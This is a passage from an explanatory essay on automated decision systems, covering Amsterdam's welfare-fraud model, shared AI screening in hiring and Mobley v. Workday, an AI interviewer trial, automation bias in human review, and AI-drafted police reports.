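The journalists' analysis has its own limits. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals for eight demographic characteristics, such as gender, nationality and parenthood, before and after reweighting. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. More seriously, the city repeated parts of its own work and couldn't fully reproduce them.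 It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain.

Totals also can't show which individuals a change affects. They show that wrong flags moved from one group towards another, but not how many of the people the model wrongly flagged would not have been flagged by caseworkers. In the invented trial, that number was 50. Nobody knows the number for Amsterdam, and it couldn't be worked out even from individual records, because staff and the model never screened the pilot's applications independently.

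Amsterdam's case is unusually well documented because the city tested its own staff and then let outsiders examine the model. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of such systems in use are comparatively rare. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) likewise found very little published evidence that risk profiling works in practice.

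### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed in April to drop the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

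Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. That was a reasonable request given how little the pilot could establish, provided that caseworkers screened the same applications in the meantime. But the city had reason to be cautious. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which authorities using a risk-profiling algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

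Some critics would have objected to the model even if it had tested better. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had called for an end to the experiment. Its members argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everybody's personal data through a model was disproportionate. In response, the developers removed age and some other variables, but this did not address the objection to profiling itself. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

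When the city dropped the model, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. The city had ended the pilot because it couldn't rule out discrimination by the model, but it didn't hold the caseworkers to that standard. A month before the pilot ended, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office, the city's executive had agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

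## One screening system for many employers

Smart Check would have served one city, but a hiring tool can serve thousands of employers at once, so it matters whether those employers wrongly reject the same people. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another. Few rejected applicants appeal, so applying elsewhere is the main way to correct a mistaken rejection, and it works because the next recruiter may judge the applicant differently.

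Suppose 1,000 qualified people all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects half of them. If the employers' errors are independent, so that one rejection makes the next no more likely, an applicant's chance of ten rejections is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and we would expect all ten employers to reject about one person. If the employers instead share a deterministic screen, which always gives the same answer to the same application, all ten reject the same 500 people.

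Real recruiters fall in between, because they share some prejudices. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants have a feature that most recruiters dislike, so each recruiter rejects 90% of them and 40% of everyone else. Each employer still rejects half of the applicants, but about 70 people now get ten rejections.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | One shared screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections per employer | 500 | 500 | 500 |
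| Wrong rejections in total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People whom all ten reject | about 1 | about 70 | 500 |

The first two rows are the same in every column, so no employer could discover the problem by auditing its own decisions. Somebody would have to compare outcomes across employers. The errors are correlated, meaning they fall on the same people each time because the decisions share a model, data or method.

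Recruiters' prejudices seem to vary. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which draws on earlier research, discrimination before language models differed greatly from firm to firm. An applicant who met a prejudiced recruiter was still treated unfairly, but could try other employers.

### When arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

Creel and Hellman argue that whether a baseless rejection wrongs an applicant depends partly on how many employers use the same criterion. A baseless criterion used by one employer mostly hurts that employer, but if many use it, it can shut a person out of much of the job market for no good reason. They think this is wrong even if the people shut out have no race, sex or other social category in common.

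In a well-known case, one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm shuts more people out, mainly because the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers choose. Suppose the ten employers have 300 jobs between them. Then 700 of the 1,000 qualified applicants won't get one, whether or not the employers share a screen. An employer whose first choice goes elsewhere moves down its list, so the runner-up at one firm may well get the job at the next.

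This is right about the total, but it leaves out how the chances are distributed. In the ten-employer example, the shared screen leaves 500 people with no chance, while the other 500 compete for 300 jobs. With independent recruiters, nearly everyone has roughly a 30% chance. Creel has argued in later work that people shut out by a shared screen could reasonably object if the chances could easily be spread, for example by having each firm randomise some of its choices. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant whom the screen removes did have a chance while preparing the application, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance when the season began. They also point out that shared algorithms change and needn't be deterministic.

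How convincing that argument is depends largely on how long the screen stays the same. If the same 1,000 people looked for work every year, an unchanging shared screen would shut out the same 500 each time. If recruiters screened them instead, and their errors were independent from year to year, only about 3% of applicants would miss out ten years in a row.

Some decisions also have no equivalent to the fixed number of jobs. A bank can lend to everyone it considers creditworthy, and a benefits office pays everyone who qualifies. In those cases, wrongly turning one person down doesn't free up a place for anyone else.

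A shared algorithm can be better or worse for groups than several different ones. If every available algorithm ranked one group or another last, sharing one would certainly shut a whole group out, whereas using several might leave each group some jobs. If none was that biased, sharing would be safer. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone's results come from one ranking. Even one model can be hard to correct, as in Amsterdam, but ten would probably have been harder.

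### How a more accurate tool can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can lose by sharing a screening tool, even one that is better than their own recruiters. They call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Their proof does not assume a comparable disaster.

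Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm can get its ranking from its own recruiter or from an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking.

If two firms hire in turn using the same algorithm, the second gets the runner-up, because the first has already hired the top-ranked candidate. If each firm uses its own recruiter instead, and the recruiters disagree about who is best, the second firm can still hire its recruiter's favourite. In many versions of the model, that candidate is a better choice than the algorithm's runner-up.

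Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to an employer. A recruiter ranks the best candidate last 14.3% of the time, and the algorithm does so 12.7% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they share one ranking, so the best candidate goes unhired whenever she is ranked last, or 12.7% of the time. If they use separate recruiters, she goes unhired only if the first recruiter picks someone else and the second prefers the other remaining candidate. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, this happens 11.6% of the time. So the best candidate is more likely to be hired when both firms use recruiters, even though each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm.

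The firms will still choose the algorithm. Each firm does better with the more accurate ranking, whichever method its rival uses, because it might get to pick first. But when both use the algorithm, they end up with slightly worse hires than if neither had been able to buy it.

The loss is small, though. In this example, the combined value of the two hires falls by about 0.25%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with three firms and four candidates in which each firm's expected result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. They give another with a loss of about 4%, but the candidates' values there average zero, which inflates the percentage. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms gain from sharing it. Under another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference.

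Later work is also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst-case loss in a related model of a hiring market and finds that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to the shared ranking instead of just following it. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one, which would keep the benefit of several opinions, but they are unsure whether this is practical. The harm to employers is therefore a weaker objection to shared tools than the harm to the people those tools repeatedly reject.

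### How often language models make the same mistakes

Ten employers who buy from ten vendors may still wrongly reject the same applicants if the vendors' systems have components in common. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether sharing components leads different systems to fail the same people. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. The results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended on how the developers had adapted it.

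Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They first took the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but it still means that models from different vendors are less independent than they seem.

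They then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own for 450 of the 1,800 pairs. The errors of two models of typical accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. That figure is probably too high, because if a researcher rated a good CV too low, every model that rated it correctly would appear to have made the same mistake.

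In a simulation of how such similarity could affect applicants, 20 firms filled the same kind of job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used one of the 20 models, picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the 20% were no doubt unsuited to the job, so that figure isn't a rate of wrongful exclusion.

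Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm fills one job and moves down its list when someone turns it down. The applicants who got jobs did better when all firms used a single model, because several firms wanted the same people, who could then choose among the offers. Firms got the best hires when each used one of the newest models, which were the most accurate even though their errors overlapped. But with a single model, someone who applied to 30 firms was only about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

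In other tests, models often disagreed. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three models sorted 463 candidate-job pairs into three categories and all agreed on only 96 (21%). In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models disagreed in their final judgements on 39% of CVs. This is evidence against a perfect monoculture, but part of the disagreement in the first test came from differences in strictness. One model considered 80% of candidates a match and another only 20%, so those two would disagree about at least 60% of candidates even if they ranked everybody in the same order. A model's strictness would make little difference to employers who interview a fixed number of people, because they care about the order.

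The models can share biases as well as random mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* asked models from ten providers to choose whom to call back for an interview, and found correlated biases that would leave applicants from some groups with no callbacks more often than others. Models given further training, usually to make them follow instructions, were 3.6% less likely to choose older workers than versions without it. Developers who train their models in similar ways could independently introduce the same bias.

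None of these experiments examined hiring systems in use. Employers give a model their own instructions, criteria and cut-offs, which could make its decisions either more or less varied.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A central dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*, the largest current test of such tools in an American court, is whether employers who use the same vendor share one screen. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, saying that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

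In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have. The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to reject those classes and break up the group suing over age, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

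Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, but it says each chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built the features and trained them on different data. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

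If this account is accurate, it answers much of the worry about monoculture, because customers of the same vendor who set their own criteria, or never switch the features on, aren't using the same screen. But two employers who ask for different skills may still rely on the same model to determine whether "ran a shop" counts as management experience. The court has not decided how much the customers' settings change the results.

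Workday adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a reasonable caution against treating repeated rejection as proof of a shared fault, since someone with an independent 2% chance at each job would have a 13% chance of 100 rejections in a row. But most applicants get rejection or silence from most employers, so the similar outcomes don't show that the features have no effect. Testing that would require comparing how often similar applicants succeed with and without them.

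### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

A tool that repeats its errors can still make fewer errors than recruiters do. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of the pairs that differed in relevant qualifications. Models had more trouble when the CVs were similar, which is where recruiters most need help. The study also used test CVs and didn't measure how candidates performed once hired.

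*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) provides the best evidence from real hiring. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for customer service jobs in the Philippines on behalf of 43 large American and European clients. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

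The agent said at the start that it was an AI. It used the recruiters' interview guide and asked follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A human recruiter still decided whether to make an offer, after reviewing the interview and the test.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
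| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 10,000 applications, the AI interviewer led to 103 more offers and 80 more people still in the job after a month. If recruiters had simply become more lenient, many of the extra hires would probably have left quickly. A 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* by Jabarian and Henkel adds that the productivity of the people hired didn't fall. Only 15% of the company's recruiters who were surveyed had predicted a higher offer rate.

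One possible reason is that the AI's interviews were more thorough. In the transcripts, half of them covered ten or more of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. A recruiter who is tired or behind schedule may skip questions, so whoever makes the decision knows less about the applicant. The AI's interviews also took place much sooner, which may have helped because these applicants often apply to several agencies at once and take the first good offer.

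Applicants mostly accepted the change. Of those who had a choice, 78% picked the AI, and applicants interviewed by the AI were almost exactly as satisfied as those interviewed by a person. In a survey that only 14% of recipients completed, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, against 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. But the transcripts show that 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and that the AI had technical trouble in 7% of cases. The overall results include these cases.

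This is strong evidence that automating one stage of hiring can serve the employer's purpose, and better evidence than most organisations have for their current methods. It comes from one recruitment company, one country and one kind of entry-level job, a limit that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also notes. Jabarian thinks today's voice AI best suits high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. He became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended.

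The study's design can't show what would happen if every agency used the same agent. Their offers could not all rise by 12% unless their clients also created more jobs. Technical failures would also matter more. An applicant who runs into a random failure can try another agency and will probably be fine, but one whose accent or stammer the software handles badly will meet the same problem everywhere. In the study, 131 recruiters still made the decisions, and their judgements could differ even though one agent had asked the questions.

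Even letting applicants choose a human interviewer can have side effects. Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores, so an employer can learn something about applicants from their choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, built on data from the same experiment, in which weaker applicants are worse off when employers take that choice into account than when employers assign interviewers at random.

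### When applicants use AI too

A screening method can also stop working because applicants change what they send. A cover letter tailored to one job used to take time and some skill, so it gave employers a clue to the applicant's ability and interest. A language model can now write such a letter in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business), so any information beyond the price is valuable. Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. They found that employers were willing to pay considerably more for freelancers who sent tailored applications before language models, but not afterwards.

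Freelance bids are an extreme case, because the employer has little other information. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people, which they can do only if they can tell which letters those are.

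A company can therefore keep the same screening software and rules, yet the software may no longer select the kind of people it used to. If the company tested the software on applications from 2021, it tested how well the software judged letters that applicants wrote themselves. A recruiter who learned the job in those years also learned it from such letters, although she may notice that every letter has started to sound alike.

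A shared screening system also gives applicants more reason to adapt to it. If ten employers judge applications in ten ways, a phrase that impresses one may do nothing for the others. If they all use one system, an applicant who finds out what it rewards can use that knowledge with all ten, each time at the expense of an equally good applicant who never hears of it.

Employers who no longer trust letters may turn to interviews, which are harder to hand over to a chatbot. AI makes it affordable to interview everyone, but not everyone takes part. In one experiment, *Better Together* (2025) invited all 4,323 applicants for four advertised positions to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. A second experiment, in which the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, had a similar completion rate of about 25%. Those who finish may be the keenest applicants, or the ones with free time and a quiet room.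 An employer that considers only them has changed which applicants it assesses before the software judges anyone.

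## What the remaining human reviewers do

In the Philippine trial, an AI conducted interviews but recruiters still decided whom to hire. Police in London decide whether to stop a person the cameras have matched, and in Amsterdam an enforcement officer checked each flag. When asked whether automation has changed a task, organisations often argue that a human still makes the decision, so the software only gives advice.

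*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defines the word.

A reviewer who remains may be doing a different job. A caseworker at a benefits office used to open a file, notice whatever looked odd, and decide whether to investigate. Now the file reaches her with a high risk score, and she decides whether to agree with it. Because she sees the score first, she is likely to read the file looking for whatever caused it, and a deposit she would once have passed over may now look like the explanation.

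A reviewer may never learn what raised a case's risk score. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a civil servant had to review each file the risk system flagged but got no information about why it was flagged, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*. An official who finds nothing wrong with such a file can't tell whether the system made a mistake or she missed something.

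Disagreeing can also mean more work and more risk for her than agreeing. She might accept a flag with one click but need a written reason or a supervisor's approval to reject it. If she clears a family that turns out to have been overpaid, the records will show that she ignored a warning, but if she opens an investigation that finds nothing, she has followed the procedure. Australia's aged care assessors can't reject the software's funding level at all.

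### Thirty minutes or two

The hypothetical agency that checked a million files got 140,000 flags a year, 95,000 of them wrong. Spending 30 minutes on each flag would take 70,000 hours a year, or about 41 full-time reviewers working 1,700 hours each. At two minutes per flag, the agency would need fewer than three.

A reviewer who has 30 minutes for each flagged case can read the file, compare it with last year's and ring the family, while one who has two minutes can look at the score and skim a page. In both cases, the agency can truthfully say that a person reviews every flag.

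Budgets push agencies towards the shorter review. Suppose the agency used to have 23 caseworkers and got the money for the software by promising to keep only three. Those three have 5,100 hours a year between them, or about 2.2 minutes per flag. Managers agreed to that staffing level before they knew how many flags there would be, so none of them has to decide that two minutes is enough. To give each flag 30 minutes, the agency would have to hire 38 more people and explain why it now needs more caseworkers than before it bought the software.

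A rule meant to make reviewers careful can make this worse. If the agency requires a ten-minute note for every rejected flag, rejecting all 95,000 wrong ones would take about 15,800 hours. The three reviewers have a third of that time, so they can keep up only by accepting most of the flags they see.

### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Even reviewers with enough time often defer to software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads people to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Green cites a study of an earlier facial recognition system in London, in which police judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were.

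In several places, American judges frequently overrode risk tools that recommended releasing a defendant, which led to more people in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. A reviewer who feels free to disagree with a tool can therefore add errors as well as remove them.

Reviewers can improve on the software only if they disagree with it in the right cases. If the agency's reviewers rejected half of the flags at random, they would spare 47,500 people a wrong letter, but they would also miss 22,500 real errors, and precision would stay at 32%.

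Green argues that judging whether a model's recommendation is correct is harder than making the original decision. Agencies adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. In several experiments, explanations of a model's recommendations led people to trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

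The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a fault in the computer system that scores calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. For most calls, hotline staff see a risk score from 1 to 20, which they use to help decide whether to send someone to investigate the family. The system marks the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate those. For a time after the tool was introduced in August 2016, the system filled in some of the model's inputs incorrectly, often as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

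De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether staff had followed the scores blindly. They compared the score staff saw with the one the model should have produced, using data on 11,802 reports to the hotline from before and after the tool's introduction. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Outcomes also supported the staff's decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

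Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the system had marked "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66% of all the cases marked "mandatory". Some of the families investigated by mistake may have needed it anyway, because most wrong scores were close to the right ones.

The tool showed these staff only a number, so they had no more explanation than the Dutch officials. But they had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history in the county's database, which still had the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the access to information and the earlier experience both probably helped, though the study couldn't test them separately. It is unclear whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. An agency could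 therefore have good reviewers in the first year and worse ones ten years later, even if the software and review procedure stayed the same.

Green mentions the Allegheny result but thinks most evidence points the other way. He wants agencies to show that their form of review works before they adopt a system, and to get public approval, rather than drop human review and let software decide alone. One promising method is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice. For the benefits office, this would mean reading the file before seeing the score, and reading the file takes much longer than two minutes.

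He also worries about who gets the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the people who handled the investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A reviewer who can't realistically catch most errors may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame for them.

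### Police reports that begin with an AI draft

AI software that drafts police reports changes what officers do, even though they keep full power to edit the drafts. A police report records what an officer did, saw and remembers, and the officer may have to swear to it. In minor cases, the report is often the only account besides the defendant's that prosecutors and judges have when they decide on charges, plea bargains and sentences (Stanley, 2024, *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union).

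In April 2024 Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, launched Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a first-person report, with gaps for details the officer has to add. The officer edits the draft and signs it.

An officer used to write her report from memory. With Draft One, she starts with a draft written in her voice and checks whether it matches what she remembers. Stanley objects that memory is malleable, so the draft can change what she remembers. A report written from memory also gave a court evidence separate from the recording. If the report mostly restates the recording, the court has the recording and a summary of it.

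Suppose an officer searches a car without a good reason, and the camera's microphone picks up a passenger muttering about drugs, which the officer didn't hear. If the AI's draft includes the remark, the report contains a justification the officer didn't have at the time. The draft can also omit a justification the officer did have, because a transcript leaves out anything the officer saw but didn't mention aloud. The digital rights group EFF quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who made this point about transcripts, and notes that officers then have to add such details themselves.

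Before AI drafts existed, police departments had already begun to let officers watch body-camera footage first and write their reports afterward. According to Farber (2024), most of the largest American departments with body cameras usually allow this. Anderson (2025) reports that researchers, legal scholars and civil liberties groups object to it. *Truth can be obscured by bodycam footage* (University of Sydney, 2020) describes an experiment in which watching the footage usually made people's statements more complete and accurate, though some left out true details. A report based on a recording can therefore be more accurate than one written from memory but weaker as independent evidence.

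An AI draft can also introduce errors that aren't in the recording. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of it, and some of them received a version with false details. The false details worsened their memory of the incident and influenced how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

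Having participants actively look for errors, or watch body camera footage, largely prevented this. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract by the same researchers, calls the protection partial. The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there may be harder to mislead. One drawback of watching the footage is that it makes the officer's account depend even more on the recording.

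### What writing the report does for the officer

The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson makes the main legal argument against these drafts in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. According to Mary Fan's review for Jotwell, he warns that a draft can change the legal meaning of an incident. For example, the lawfulness of a search may depend on whether the officer noticed a bulge in a man's jacket before or after grabbing him. A language model predicts what usually comes next in such a report, so it may blur the order of events or add a typical detail that makes a weak reason for an arrest look adequate.

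Ferguson also thinks that having to write reports restrains the police. Writing down why she stopped someone reminds an officer that she needed a reason, and the paperwork that follows an arrest discourages her from making a doubtful one. If software does the paperwork, arrests take less work, much as GPS reduced the work of tracking a suspect.

Many police reports are already formulaic. Officers copy standard passages and change the names and dates, and Ferguson acknowledges that a lot of report writing consists of filling in blanks. An AI draft may therefore change little in a routine shoplifting case, although an officer who pastes in a stock phrase still has to choose it. The draft matters more in unusual cases, where no standard passage fits and the officer would have had to find her own words.

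The argument about arrests also depends on whether the software saves time. Axon has advertised Draft One by quoting a police officer who said it cut time spent on reports by 82%. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested this by randomly assigning 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One (42 officers) or write as usual (43 officers). They measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

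Draft One made no significant difference to how long reports took. In the main analysis, its users took about 30 minutes less per report on average, but a few extremely long times made that figure too uncertain to mean much. Excluding the 5% of reports that took longest, officers who wrote as usual took about 47 minutes and Draft One users took about three minutes more. Those results are compatible with a saving of around four minutes, but not with one near 82%. Adams and colleagues suggest that officers spend much of the time entering data about people and property, which Draft One didn't do for them, and that templates already sped up the writing.

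This was one department using an early version, and faster drafts could save time elsewhere. But other results are similar. Techdirt reports that Anchorage stopped using Draft One, citing a lack of time savings. The ACLU mentions a 2025 study of a different tool that added 18.5 minutes per incident. If the paperwork takes as long as before, it still discourages doubtful arrests, unless officers find checking a draft less tiresome than writing one.

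When officers in understaffed departments spend the time AI saves them on checking its drafts, they may be using hours their managers have already assigned to patrols. Axon says trials of Draft One saved about an hour per officer per day, which gives a department an extra eight-hour shift for every eight officers using it, according to Police Magazine. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that at least half of a police department's workload could probably be automated, and that understaffed departments were moving money from hiring to technology.

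### Who checks the draft

Axon defends Draft One partly on quality. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes a double-blind study in which reports written with Draft One scored better than officers' own on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon concedes on its product page that AI "isn't infallible" and says it therefore requires a person to review every report.

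To check whether officers read the drafts, a department can have Axon's software insert an absurd sentence, such as one about a flying squirrel, which an attentive officer will delete. But Stanley notes that Smith admitted most departments didn't want to use this feature. Draft One was also unavailable by default for felonies and arrests, but Axon executives said departments were rapidly removing those restrictions.

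A supervisor usually reads the report next. Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, and other researchers later tested this second check. According to their summary, 92 police supervisors, who averaged almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, rated 80 reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. When asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

Overall, the supervisors rated the two kinds of report about equally, but they rated the AI-assisted ones as less accurate and less complete. The difference in accuracy would move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile, Adams told the ACLU. The lower completeness was to be expected, since the drafts were made only from audio. The supervisors still approved about 22% of each kind, so they were strict but didn't filter out the reports they considered less accurate.

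The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence. Only 20 of the 80 reports were AI-assisted, and the supervisors judged how accurate a report seemed without knowing what had happened. Newer models may write better drafts than the version tested. But even a better model can't report what the microphone didn't pick up, and the supervisor reading the report wasn't there to notice what is missing.

### Disclosure and the first draft

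If neither the officer nor the supervisor catches an error, a defence lawyer might, but only if she can find out which words came from the software. Draft One originally didn't keep its drafts. EFF reported that an Axon manager said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. American prosecutors have to give the defence any evidence that suggests the defendant may be innocent, and a draft that differs from the signed report could be such evidence. If the draft had a man "walking towards" the officer and the final report had him "charging", the defence would want to ask who changed it and why.

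Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah requires a disclaimer and makes officers certify that they checked the report, according to EFF. California's SB 524 (Penal Code section 13663) requires the report to name the AI program and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign a statement that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI worked from.

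Axon seems to have adapted. The contents of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) list a report on the retention of original AI-generated drafts.

A lawyer who has the first draft can see what the officer changed. If the officer changed nothing, the lawyer can't tell whether the officer checked every sentence or none. The draft also can't show what the officer would have written without it. The law covers only the first draft, so if an officer generates several, the department may not have to keep the others.

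The law also defines AI narrowly, as systems that write reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it might not cover an officer who types a few words into an ordinary chatbot. Something similar has happened at the federal level, where state law doesn't apply. According to HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness*, a judge criticised immigration officials over use-of-force reports that were written with ChatGPT and didn't match body camera footage. One agent had given the chatbot a sentence and several images and asked for a "professional narrative".

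None of these rules requires officers to record what they remember before they see a draft. Stanley suggests that officers do this by describing the incident aloud, which would still spare them the typing. Software would transcribe the account and tidy it up for the officer to edit. The department would keep the audio so that anyone who doubted the report could listen to the officer's original account.

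## What the law treats as a change that needs review

California's rules on AI-written police reports apply whenever an officer uses a certain kind of software, regardless of how much it changes her job. Most laws that can require an organisation to carry out a new review similarly define an event, and the organisation's lawyers have to work out whether its plans fit the definition.

To decide whether a change needs review, the managers of the benefits office would probably compare the new system with the caseworkers it replaced, but few laws use that comparison. Under some laws, lawyers compare the system with an older device or with last year's version of the same software. Under others, they check whether its use is on a list of sensitive uses, or whether men and women pass at similar rates. An organisation can therefore transform a task without triggering a particular law, or trigger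 one with a change that hardly affects anybody.

### New York's robot dog

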